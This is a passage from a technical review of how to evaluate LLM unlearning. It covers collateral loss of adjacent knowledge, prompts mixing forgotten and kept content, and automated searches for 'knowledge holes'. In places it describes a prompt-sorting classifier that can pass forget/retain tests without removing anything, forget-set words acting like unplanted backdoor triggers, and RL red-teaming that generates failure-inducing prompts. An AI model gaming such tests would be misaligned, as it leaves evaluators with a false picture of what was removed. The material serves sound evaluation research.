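Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all eight lowered accuracy most near the target subject. Under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. TAR and gradient ascent with a retain term caused steep losses at every distance. An earlier study had reported minimal loss for the same models on MMLU. The loss also depended on when training stopped, since accuracy kept falling under RMU but fell early and then partly recovered under ELM.

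The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve on four model families. Rinberg and colleagues make the same claim for RMU, but the RMU runs they list cover only Llama and Zephyr.

Accuracy was also far lower on the original WMDP questions than on questions about their nearest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses the exact test items and leaves the surrounding knowledge mostly intact. But part of the gap could arise because WMDP asks for specialist knowledge, while the new questions come from an encyclopedia. Under a dual-use boundary, keeping the encyclopedia facts may be the right outcome.

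The correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters, which makes the curves harder to read. The correct answer is C for 44.1 per cent of the questions and A for only 10.2 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect a comparison of two models on the same questions, but it would if unlearning changed which letter the model prefers when it doesn't know the answer.

Topics also overlap, so an article that ranks 600th for anthrax may rank third for another of the 584 topics, and the test counts it at both distances. Each question appears at almost eight distances on average. Some of the loss at long range may therefore come from articles that are close to another forgotten topic. Assigning each article only its smallest distance, an option that Rinberg and colleagues mention, would remove this problem.

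### A boundary written fact by fact

In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues decided for each question whether the model should keep the answer, which nobody did for RippleBench. For each of their four topics, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro extract 25 facts, which they checked with ChatGPT and by hand. A fact counts as forgotten only if no question about it brings out the answer. Some questions name the disaster, some give the answer and ask for the event, and some require several steps of reasoning and never name the event.

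The nearest tier of retain questions covers the broader subject that the forgotten facts belong to. For the Challenger disaster, this is the shuttle itself, with questions such as what year it first flew. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, and later tiers cover other accidents and space missions. The groups that copy the form of the forget questions or reuse their words test whether the model is reacting only to wording.

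Peleg and colleagues first used the narrower training set, which left out the nearest tier and both wording groups, to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the disaster. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions the models had not been trained on. The PDU method treats retention as a constraint on forgetting.

| Method | Tier 0 (the shuttle) | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Same words | General knowledge |
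|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

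Four of the six methods removed all of the model's knowledge about the shuttle, and only gradient ascent lost more than two points on general knowledge. RMU kept almost all of tiers 1 to 15 but lost 14 points on questions that reuse the forbidden words. Peleg and colleagues found that the RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case. The model repeated the word "Answer" when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". RMU's good scores elsewhere are also less impressive because its model still produced each of the 25 target facts in response to at least one question.

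JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method. Its retain term compares the new model's predictions with the original model's by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and puts half the weight on the first token of each answer. Its forget term trains the model to refuse in a complete sentence, even after it has started to give the forbidden answer. During training, every retain question comes with a forget question of the same form, so the form can't tell the model when to refuse. The combined loss is

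$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r\,L_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's output scores, and ε is a tiny constant. The factor α shrinks the forget term early in training, when its gradient would otherwise swamp the retain term.

With the narrow training set, JensUn++ still lost all of tier 0. It did much better with the full set, which includes half of the tier 0 questions. In the main experiment, Peleg and colleagues used the full set and removed the four topics one after another. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in per cent.

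| Method | Target facts still revealed | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 38.0 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO with a retain term | 29.0 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33.0 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

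MMLU scores changed by less than a point for every method, while tier 0 losses ranged from 5 to 27 points. JensUn++ produced the most forgetting and the smallest tier 0 loss. That loss is hard to measure because the published percentages fit a total of only 75 tier 0 questions, so the fall from 44.0 to 38.7 is a net loss of four correct answers. The 21-point gap between JensUn++ and gradient ascent is 16 answers, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

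### Facts that share a passage

Facts about the same subject also tend to appear in the same texts, so damage that seems to depend on subject matter could partly depend on how the training data is arranged. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) separated these two effects by training models on different arrangements of the same 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. In one arrangement, every training text held a single fact. In another, a paragraph wove together all the facts about a person. A third also used paragraphs but gave each fact its own sentence. Wu and colleagues then removed 100 randomly chosen facts, so most paragraphs contained both facts to forget and facts to keep.

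They ran each method at increasing strength and plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept remained against how much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remained. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both kinds disappear at the same rate, and higher if the knowledge meant to be forgotten disappears first. These are the areas for gradient ascent.

| Training text and target | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
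|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text, scattered facts removed | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mixed paragraph, scattered facts removed | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Paragraph with one sentence per fact, scattered facts removed | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mixed paragraph, all facts about ten people removed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, gradient ascent destroyed both at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence restored much of the difference between them. The people and facts were the same in both cases, so closeness in subject can't be the only cause of the loss. Adding a retain term did not solve the problem. For Llama, gradient ascent with this term scored 0.64 with one fact per text and 0.56 with mixed paragraphs.

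Wu and colleagues trained on a small, controlled collection. The result may be weaker for real events, which a model has usually read about in many different texts. Even so, a test of adjacent knowledge should include facts that appear in the same paragraphs as the forgotten ones.

In the experiment, Gemma's score also depended on how many wordings the training text used for each fact. The score rose from 0.57 to 0.69 when the text gave the facts to keep in three wordings and the facts to forget in one. The opposite arrangement lowered it to 0.52. Famous facts, which appear in many wordings, are probably harder to damage than obscure ones, so a test of only famous neighbouring facts would underestimate the loss.

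### Does the damage stop at the edge of the subject?

Su and colleagues, Rinberg and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues used different data and measures, and all found the largest losses closest to the target. (Why damage falls there is a matter for a later section.)

None of these studies found a general distance from the forgotten subject beyond which the damage stops. Gradient ascent harmed passages on entirely different subjects in Su and colleagues' experiment, and TAR did the same in RippleBench. Other methods may confine the damage better. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight of their methods lost accuracy far from the target, but elsewhere they describe two of them, representation rerouting and PB&J, as close to the original model at that distance. Both methods work on the model's internal activations.

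The decay is not always smooth, either. When Peleg and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term to remove the four topics from Ministral-3-3B, another small model, its score fell 14 points in tiers 1 to 10 and 20 points in the more distant tiers 11 to 15, while its MMLU score rose slightly. Training had included questions from the nearer tiers but none from the distant ones, so the retain data may have protected only the nearer subjects. An evaluator who tests only close neighbours would miss the greater damage further out.

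None of these three studies compared its models with a retrained reference, so some of the loss on knowledge closest to the target may be correct forgetting. But losses on unrelated subjects count as damage however the developer defines the target.

### A worked plan for one subject

Suppose the subject is the Challenger disaster and the developer has written a list of facts to remove. The evaluator ranks Wikipedia articles by similarity to the article on the disaster, groups them into bands of similarity and corrects obvious errors by hand. Before anyone trains a model, two people label each question as "forget", "keep" or "disputed". The questions should have short written answers, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

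A question can reveal lost knowledge only if the original model could answer it. The evaluator therefore asks the original model every question in one wording, keeps the questions it answers correctly, and scores both the original and the unlearned model on a second wording. Reusing the first wording would guarantee the original model a perfect score. If the original model knows about half the facts, as Llama did in SUITE, the evaluator has to draft about twice as many questions as the final test needs. Some should come from little-read articles, since this filter favours famous facts.

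The number of questions determines the smallest loss that the test is likely to detect. Even harmless training changes some answers. Let f be the share of answers that would change for such reasons, in equal numbers for better and worse, and n the number of questions. The smallest loss d that a paired comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly the solution of

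$$d = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{f + d - d^2}{n}}$$

The table uses an assumed value of 10 per cent for f. An evaluator can measure f by training a copy of the model on retain text alone and counting the answers that change.

| Group | Examples | Questions | Detectable loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same article or passage | The shuttle's earlier flights, the crew's earlier careers | 200 | 8 |
| Close relatives | The Columbia disaster, other shuttles | 200 | 8 |
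| Same field | Other space missions, other accidents | 400 | 5 |
| Other subjects | Roman history, cell biology | 1,200 | 3 |
| Same words, different meaning | The depth of Challenger Deep | 100 | 13 |
| Same form, different subject | The time of a 100-metre race | 100 | 13 |

The question groups nearest the forgotten subject can be fairly small because losses there tend to be large. With 25 questions, apparently the size of SUITE's tier 0 for one topic, the smallest detectable loss would be 31 points. That is enough to notice a method that wipes out the whole tier, but confirming a loss like the 5.3 points for JensUn++ would take about 420 questions. Other subjects need the largest group, 1,200 questions, because Su and colleagues found a loss of only 2.9 points there. Those questions are worth the effort because they can be reused for every later forgetting request.

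These limits assume that the results on different questions are independent. Results on questions from the same article often aren't, because unlearning can damage the whole article. In most groups the evaluator can limit each article to two questions, but the nearest group has few articles. With five questions per article and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, 200 questions carry about as much information as 111 independent ones, and the detectable loss rises from 8 to 12 points. The evaluator should then compute the interval by resampling whole articles. If the measured loss in this group is 6 points and the interval includes zero, the report should give the interval and state that the test could easily have missed a loss smaller than 12 points.

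## Testing prompts that mix forgotten and kept content

Tests of adjacent knowledge still ask about one thing at a time, and whoever writes the test has already marked each question as one to forget or one to keep. A method can pass such a test by sorting prompts. Suppose M is the original model and g is a classifier that returns 1 for prompts about the forgotten subject:

$$M'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a refusal} & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ M(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

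If g makes no mistakes, this system gets perfect scores for both forgetting and retention, although nothing has been removed from M. The filter on authors' names that can solve TOFU is a crude version of such a system. Thaker and colleagues tested such a filter, and it blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget questions and none of the retain questions.

A mixed prompt contains both forgotten and kept content, so neither value of g is right for it. If g returns 1, the user loses an answer the model should give, and if it returns 0, the model reveals the forgotten material. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a biological weapon. Methods that change the weights have no explicit classifier, but their forget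 and retain terms use separate texts, so training can still teach the model to tell the two kinds of text apart.

### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. In their example, the model must use birth dates and birthplaces to name first a forgotten author born in Astana, then a retained author born in Accra. A model retrained without the forgotten authors gives a vague, invented answer to the first question and correctly names the second author, Adwoa Ampomah. An unlearned model should do the same.

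Thaker and colleagues tested three methods on the task of forgetting 10 per cent of the authors. Gradient ascent and preference optimisation, which trains the model to refuse, both change the weights. Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO) instead trains a classifier to recognise forget prompts, then distorts the numbers that represent their tokens before the model processes them. (A later section covers how an early version of that classifier relied on a word in the WMDP test's template.) They used ROUGE-L to compare the answers about retained authors with the correct answers, first with each question alone and then in pairs. For the pairs, they scored only the part of the reply about the retained author when they could separate it.

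Preference optimisation and ECO scored high on single questions and much lower on pairs, because both tended to refuse the whole prompt. ECO also failed in the opposite way on the Astana and Accra pair, where it answered both questions correctly and so revealed the forgotten author. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both settings, but lower than the other two methods did on single questions. Its stability is a real advantage on mixed prompts, though its lower single-question score also left less room to fall.

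Hu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Thaker's, extended the idea to four test beds in the BLUR benchmark. It has 400 pairs for TOFU and 200 pairs that join a Harry Potter question to one about another fiction series. For WMDP, they rewrote biology and chemistry questions without the multiple-choice options and paired them with college questions on subjects such as astronomy and sociology. For RWKU, they paired 1,702 questions about celebrities with questions on subjects that GPT-4o had chosen as unrelated. They scored responses by ROUGE-L recall, in per cent, against the original model's answer to the retained question.

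| Method | TOFU, alone | TOFU, paired | WMDP, alone | WMDP, paired | RWKU, alone | RWKU, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 32.3 | 30.8 | 23.4 | 5.6 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 58.6 | 38.4 | 28.7 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 9.4 |
| NPO | 52.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 19.1 | 5.3 |
| NPO + KL | 57.2 | 35.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 5.8 |
| SCRUB | 48.4 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 10.9 |

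On TOFU, plain gradient ascent's score again hardly changes, but its rank rises from last to third. The ranking of methods changes only slightly on WMDP and not at all on RWKU. Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods often match or beat newer ones, but on WMDP and RWKU the methods that kept more had also forgotten less. On those two benchmarks, SCRUB's answers to the forget questions still shared 21 and 30 per cent of the original model's words, compared with 8 and 11 per cent for NPO.

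The size of these drops is hard to interpret because BLUR gives no score for the original model on the paired prompts. Some of the drop would appear without any unlearning, because the original model would also word its answer differently in a pair. In a published WMDP example, the original Zephyr states Euler's theorem in one form when asked about it alone and starts from a different form when the question follows one about cloning a virus. The forget question also comes first in the published examples, so a model that breaks down on it may never reach the second question.

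Joined questions are also easy to split, so Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions that need both kinds of knowledge, such as how Tolkien's One Ring and Harry Potter's Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A grader model, o3-mini, gave each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for containing nothing about Harry Potter and one for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got a 5 for forgetting, but more than 80 per cent scored below 3 for retention. One model repeated the question and got a 5 for forgetting and a 1 for retention. The original model, Llama-2-7B, may not deserve high marks either, since it wrote that the One Ring isn't a physical object.

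### One forget-related word in a harmless question

A single question can mix forgotten and kept content. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used to unlearn WMDP's biology content. They removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might be a correct answer to those. The right answer was still among the options, so the change should not lower accuracy.

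Accuracy generally rose for the original Zephyr-7B but fell for the RMU version, by 28 per cent overall and by nearly 30 per cent in college biology. These must be percentage points, because Thaker and colleagues describe the result as near random. The RMU version scored 57.1 per cent on the unmodified test, so a fall of 28 points leaves about 29, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while a relative fall of 28 per cent would leave 41.

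Accuracy fell less in college chemistry and virology. RMU had already reduced virology to about the level of guessing, so little accuracy above chance was left to lose. Virology is also a poor subject for this test, since "SARS-CoV-2" can be a plausible answer there. A variant of RMU with added adversarial training did worse than random in every category, possibly because the model often chose the inserted option. A model that always chose it would score zero.

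A single word can do this perhaps because RMU's forget term acts on every token of the hazardous text. Training can lower that term by linking the disturbed activations to words that are common in the hazardous text and rare elsewhere. The retain term is computed on Wikitext, which seldom contains those words, so it does little to break the link. A language model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens, so a disturbed word among the options can also affect the position after "Answer:", where the scoring program reads the four letters. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model, which reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", fits this explanation.

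Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested it directly. They compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which poisoned training data teaches a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Here the triggers are words from the forget set, and nobody planted them on purpose. If z stands for the activations on a clean prompt, they assume that a forget-related word adds random noise of variance η. To a first approximation, the model's output then changes by a random amount Δ:

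$$z_{\text{mixed}} = z + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta J^\top J)$$

J measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in z. Under the formula, a larger disturbance should cause more errors. In RMU, the constant c sets the length of the target vector, and when Dang and colleagues raised c, accuracy on the modified MMLU did tend to fall. The assumption that the noise is centred on zero is less convincing, because RMU pushes all forget text towards the same vector, which should produce a consistent shift in one direction.

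They also applied the swap to other methods. Hu and colleagues did the same, drawing the inserted terms at random from a list of keywords. All of these models are versions of Zephyr-7B, and the scores are percentages. MSE is a retain term that penalises squared differences between the new model's log-probabilities and the original model's.

| Study | Version | MMLU | MMLU with a swapped option |
|---|---|---|---|
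| Dang and colleagues | Original | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Dang and colleagues | NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| Dang and colleagues | NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| Dang and colleagues | Direct preference optimisation + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | NPO + KL | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 |
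| Hu and colleagues | SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 |

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the two NPO versions are less than half a point apart on ordinary MMLU, but 14 points apart when one wrong option in each question is replaced. The usual retention scores don't predict this. NPO with a KL term lost at most 2.1 points on eight other standard benchmarks, but 26 points on MMLU after the replacement.

All three studies find RMU vulnerable, but the loss ranges from 9.5 to 28 points. The inserted text may account for some of that range, since the sample prompt in Dang and colleagues' appendix contains "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus. For NPO with a KL term, the results conflict. Different keywords can't easily explain the conflict, because RMU lost about the same amount in both studies, but the strength of the unlearning might explain it. Dang and colleagues' models all scored between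 26 and 29 per cent on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, close to guessing, while Hu and colleagues measured forgetting by written answers. A model can write nonsense about a subject and still pick the right letter, so the inserted word may not disturb its choice. The prompt or scoring probably differed too, since Hu and colleagues' RMU model scores higher than Dang and colleagues' original model. Someone would have to run both sets of models on both sets of prompts to settle whether NPO or RMU is more fragile.

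Dang and colleagues took word pairs from the forget texts and measured how similar each was in meaning to its source document. The most similar pairs caused the largest drops in accuracy. Longer phrases lowered RMU's accuracy more, from 57.0 per cent on ordinary MMLU to 52.7 with two-word phrases and 41.8 with sixteen-word ones. Their results for these phrases don't include the original model, which might also do worse when a sixteen-word option appears among short ones.

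The proposed remedy is to add small random noise to the original model's activations on retain text during training, to make the unlearned model less sensitive to such disturbances. With "SARS-CoV-2" as the inserted term, this raised the score of NPO with a KL term from 29.4 to 48.0 per cent and that of RMU from 47.3 to 52.3. With the other inserted terms, RMU did not improve and lost up to two points. Testing with only one term can therefore make a remedy look more general than it is.

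### Turning a retain test into a mixed one

An evaluator can build a mixed test from the questions in an existing retain test. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the forgotten content from the effect of changing the prompt. An absurd option makes a question easier, because a model that rules it out and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time instead of a quarter. When Hu and colleagues inserted the names of TOFU's invented authors into MMLU, accuracy rose by about four to five points for all five unlearned models. Joining two questions, however, may make the task harder for any model. The evaluator therefore needs a second version of each question with a harmless insertion, and needs to test the original model on both versions too.

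1. **Choose the terms.** Take several dozen words and phrases from the forget text, some highly typical of it and some less so. Reserve half for the final score if anyone will use the test for tuning. For each one, find a harmless term of similar length and rarity.
2. **Make the multiple-choice versions.** Replace the same wrong option with the forget-related term in one version and the harmless term in the other. Leave out questions with "EXCEPT" or "NOT", questions with options such as "both A and B", and subjects where the term could be a sensible answer.
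3. **Make the written versions.** Join each retain question to a forget question in one version and to another retain question in the other. Put the retain question first in half of the prompts, ask for numbered answers, and allow enough length for both.
4. **Add questions that can't be split.** The Botox question is a model for these. Two people should agree beforehand on what a good answer contains, and discard any question on which they can't.
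5. **Run everything on the original and the unlearned model**, and on a retrained reference if one exists.

Let A be accuracy on the retained content, with u for the unlearned model, o for the original, h for the harmless insertion and f for the forget-related one. The loss due to mixing is

$$E = (A_{u,h} - A_{u,f}) - (A_{o,h} - A_{o,f})$$

Suppose the original model scores 80 per cent with harmless insertions and 79 with forget-related ones, and the unlearned model scores 76 and 58. The score drops by 1 point for the original model and 18 for the unlearned model, so E is 18 − 1 = 17 points. The four-point gap between the models on the harmless version is ordinary damage, which the evaluator should report separately.

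To estimate the standard error, the evaluator scores each answer 1 or 0, computes the same difference for every question, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Questions that share an inserted term may fail together, so a bootstrap should resample by term rather than by question.

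Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model fails. For multiple choice, the evaluator should also count how often the model picks the inserted option, since being drawn to that option is a different fault from choosing at random. For pairs of questions with written answers, the evaluator should count how many replies answer only the retained question, answer both, refuse both, or are nonsense. A reply that answers both reveals forgotten content, but a grader who checks only the retained half will count it as a success.

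## Searching for damage that fixed tests do not cover

For every test so far, a person guesses where the damage might be and writes questions about it, so the test misses the damage if the guess is wrong. The alternative is to search for damage by questioning the unlearned model and using its bad answers to choose the next questions.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, built such a search. It looks for what they call knowledge holes, which are prompts that meet four conditions:

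- The prompt is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- Nothing in the forget set answers it.

The first condition excludes meaningless prompts, which would make any model fail. The last excludes knowledge that the developer wanted to remove, but it works well only if the forget set contains nothing else. If the forget set consists of research papers that also explain ordinary biology, losing that biology doesn't count as a hole.

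### Prompts from keywords and prompts from a trained generator

Ko and colleagues collected prompts in two ways. For the adjacent prompts, a language model picked keywords from each forget text and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. Given instructions for a pipe bomb, for example, it might ask how farmers use potassium nitrate. One forget set had 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and four keywords per sample gave 200 questions. The other had 200 passages from WMDP's biology texts, and five keywords per passage gave 1,000 questions. They did not use the unlearned model to choose these questions.

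For the searched prompts, Ko and colleagues trained a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. This generator receives a seed question and writes a new question q. The unlearned model writes an answer r, and GPT-4o mini grades the pair. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the generator to make high-reward questions more likely. The main part of the reward is

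$$J(q,r) = \mathbb{1}_{q\ \text{valid}} \times \big(10 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}} + (1-\mathbb{1}_{r\ \text{gibberish}})\, c(q,r)\big)$$

Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An invalid question earns nothing, a valid question with a gibberish answer earns 10, and any other valid question earns c, which runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. (The published grading prompt uses the opposite scale, with 0 for gibberish and 10 for an invalid question, so anyone who copies it has to subtract the grade from 10.)

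With this reward alone, the generator would probably find a few prompts that work and repeat them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, met this problem when they trained a model to provoke toxic answers. Nothing in the reward gave their generator a reason to look for new prompts once it had some good ones. They added a bonus for random variation and a bonus for prompts unlike the earlier ones, and Ko and colleagues adopted both:

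$$R = \mathbb{E}\,[\,J + a\,W + b\,M\,] + d\,H(\pi) - k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

W is high when the question shares few word sequences with earlier questions, and M is high when its meaning is far from theirs. The constants a, b, d and k set the weight of each term. The KL term keeps the generator π close to an ordinary language model π_ref, so π still writes normal sentences. H is the entropy of the generator's output, which rewards variety. The seeds are a mix of the adjacent prompts and questions from the retain side.

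Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned the full 10 at any point in training. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and those that a forget text could help answer. It filtered the adjacent prompts the same way. The researchers then removed near-duplicates from the searched prompts and chose a subset about as diverse as the adjacent set. For RMU, the first filter reduced 1,627 searched prompts to 359, and the second reduced those to 75.

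### Results for four methods

The search covered the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, and three unlearned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. One of the three was made with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers to the harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded written answers from 1 to 10, and the percentages are the share of answers graded 1. The other columns show scores before and after unlearning.

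| Method | Adjacent prompts | Searched prompts | MMLU | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 0.553 → 0.553 |
| LLMU | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 0.560 → 0.607 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 0.560 → 0.581 |
| NPO + prediction loss | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 0.560 → 0.575 |

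The original models got the lowest grade on none of the adjacent prompts and at most 1 per cent of the searched ones. RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage, since scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, the graded conversation test, barely changed. The fixed tests did show some of the damage from LLMU, which lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.6 points and accuracy on ARC-easy, a school science test, from 0.799 to 0.692. Ko and colleagues call such differences modest, but a careful evaluator would have investigated them.

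TruthfulQA scores rose for the three Mistral models, all of which had trained on the benchmark's 817 questions as their retain set. Ko and colleagues think this probably explains the rise. RMU used Wikitext as its retain set instead, and its TruthfulQA score didn't change.

The methods produce different kinds of bad answers. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the gradient-ascent model repeated the word "here". The LLMU model often wrote readable sentences about something else, such as a remark about raw fish in reply to a question on dental care. On the searched prompts, LLMU's answers averaged 2.69 out of 5 for fluency but 1.07 for relevance, so a fluency score would understate the damage from LLMU. The other three methods scored below 1.3 on both.

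For the Mistral models, the search found prompts on subjects far from drugs and weapons, including food, history and folklore. For RMU, the prompts stayed close to the unlearning target, with topics such as vaccine development and virus detection. Ko and colleagues use "latent knowledge" to mean broad, unrelated subjects, so the term doesn't fit their RMU results.

### What the percentages measure

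Each searched prompt was included because it had already produced a terrible answer. In the final scoring, 74 of the 75 prompts (98.7 per cent) got the lowest grade. This is good evidence that RMU's failures are real and repeatable, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one.

Failures look less common when counted against all the questions the search tried. Ko and colleagues trained the generator for 50 epochs with 128 episodes. If that means 128 questions per epoch, the generator wrote 6,400 questions for each model, and between 21 and 30 per cent of them earned the full reward. For RMU, only 359, or 5.6 per cent, also passed the first filter. Even these rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary questions, because training steered the generator towards failures.

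Ko and colleagues also ran the search on earlier versions of the LLMU model, saved during unlearning. The harmful answer rate is the share of replies to the forget set that gave real help with the harmful request.

| Training step | Harmful answers | Adjacent prompts at lowest grade | Average grade, searched prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0.0% | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% | 1.27 | 6.32 |
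| 740 | 0% | 38.5% | 1.13 | 5.08 |

Between steps 600 and 740, the failure rate on the adjacent prompts rose from almost zero to more than a third, while the average grade on the searched prompts hardly changed. The searched grade was already near the bottom of the scale at step 400, so it can't distinguish a model that fails in a few places from one that fails in many. Most of the visible damage came while training removed the last 4 per cent of harmful answers, which is two of the 50 samples. Ko and colleagues stopped the three Mistral runs only when harmful answers reached zero, and a slightly looser rule might have given developers a much better model.

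Searches also find high failure rates in models that have not undergone unlearning. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched Wikipedia for facts that models get wrong. DeepSeek-V3, one such model, got 42 per cent of the questions from this search wrong, compared with 26 per cent of those from an older search method. Since the model was the same, a failure rate on searched questions partly measures how good the search is.

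The adjacent prompts are better evidence of how often the methods fail because nobody chose them for their results. RMU failed on 48 of 105, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 55 per cent if the prompts are treated as independent. However, the filter removed 895 of the 1,000 RMU prompts but only 39 of the 200 for the other methods. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of harmless text in the biology passages, which overlaps with the questions. RMU's failure rate on all 1,000 prompts could be anywhere from 4.8 per cent, if it answered every removed question well, to 94 per cent, if it failed on all of them. Grading those answers as well would have taken little extra work and narrowed this range.

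The filter may also have passed some prompts about knowledge that was meant to be removed. It seems to have compared each prompt with the 200 sampled passages, while the released RMU model may have trained on other passages from the same collection. One searched prompt that passed was about why laboratories use a standard protocol to inactivate viruses, knowledge that some developers might want removed. Ko and colleagues report no human check of the filter's decisions. The search and filter also don't fully enforce the definition's second condition, because neither requires a good answer from the original model. The original Mistral's average grade on the searched prompts was only about 6.

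It is also uncertain how much the results vary between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the weights instead of a small added set. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.70 to an average of 6.62, but 24 per cent of adjacent prompts and 61 per cent of searched prompts got the lowest grade. The average grade on adjacent prompts fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05, so the harm can differ greatly from one run to another. They report a p-value of 0.016 for this fall, which matches a test that treats nine sets of answers from three models as nine independent results. Counting each model once gives a p-value between 0.2 and 0.3.

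The 2.9-point loss that Su and colleagues found on unrelated subjects also came from questions written without using the unlearned model. The two studies don't conflict, because their methods and question formats were different. But a failure rate of 98.7 per cent is very far from typical.

### Two attempts at repair

The obvious repair is to train the model on the prompts the search found. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the finished model on the found prompts, using either the ordinary prediction loss or a KL term. In the second, they started again from the original model with a new retain set of 600 searched prompts, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA. They applied unlearning to the model, searched again and repeated this for three rounds. After every repair, they searched again and found new prompts.

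| Version | Harmful answers | Adjacent prompts at lowest grade | Newly searched prompts at lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
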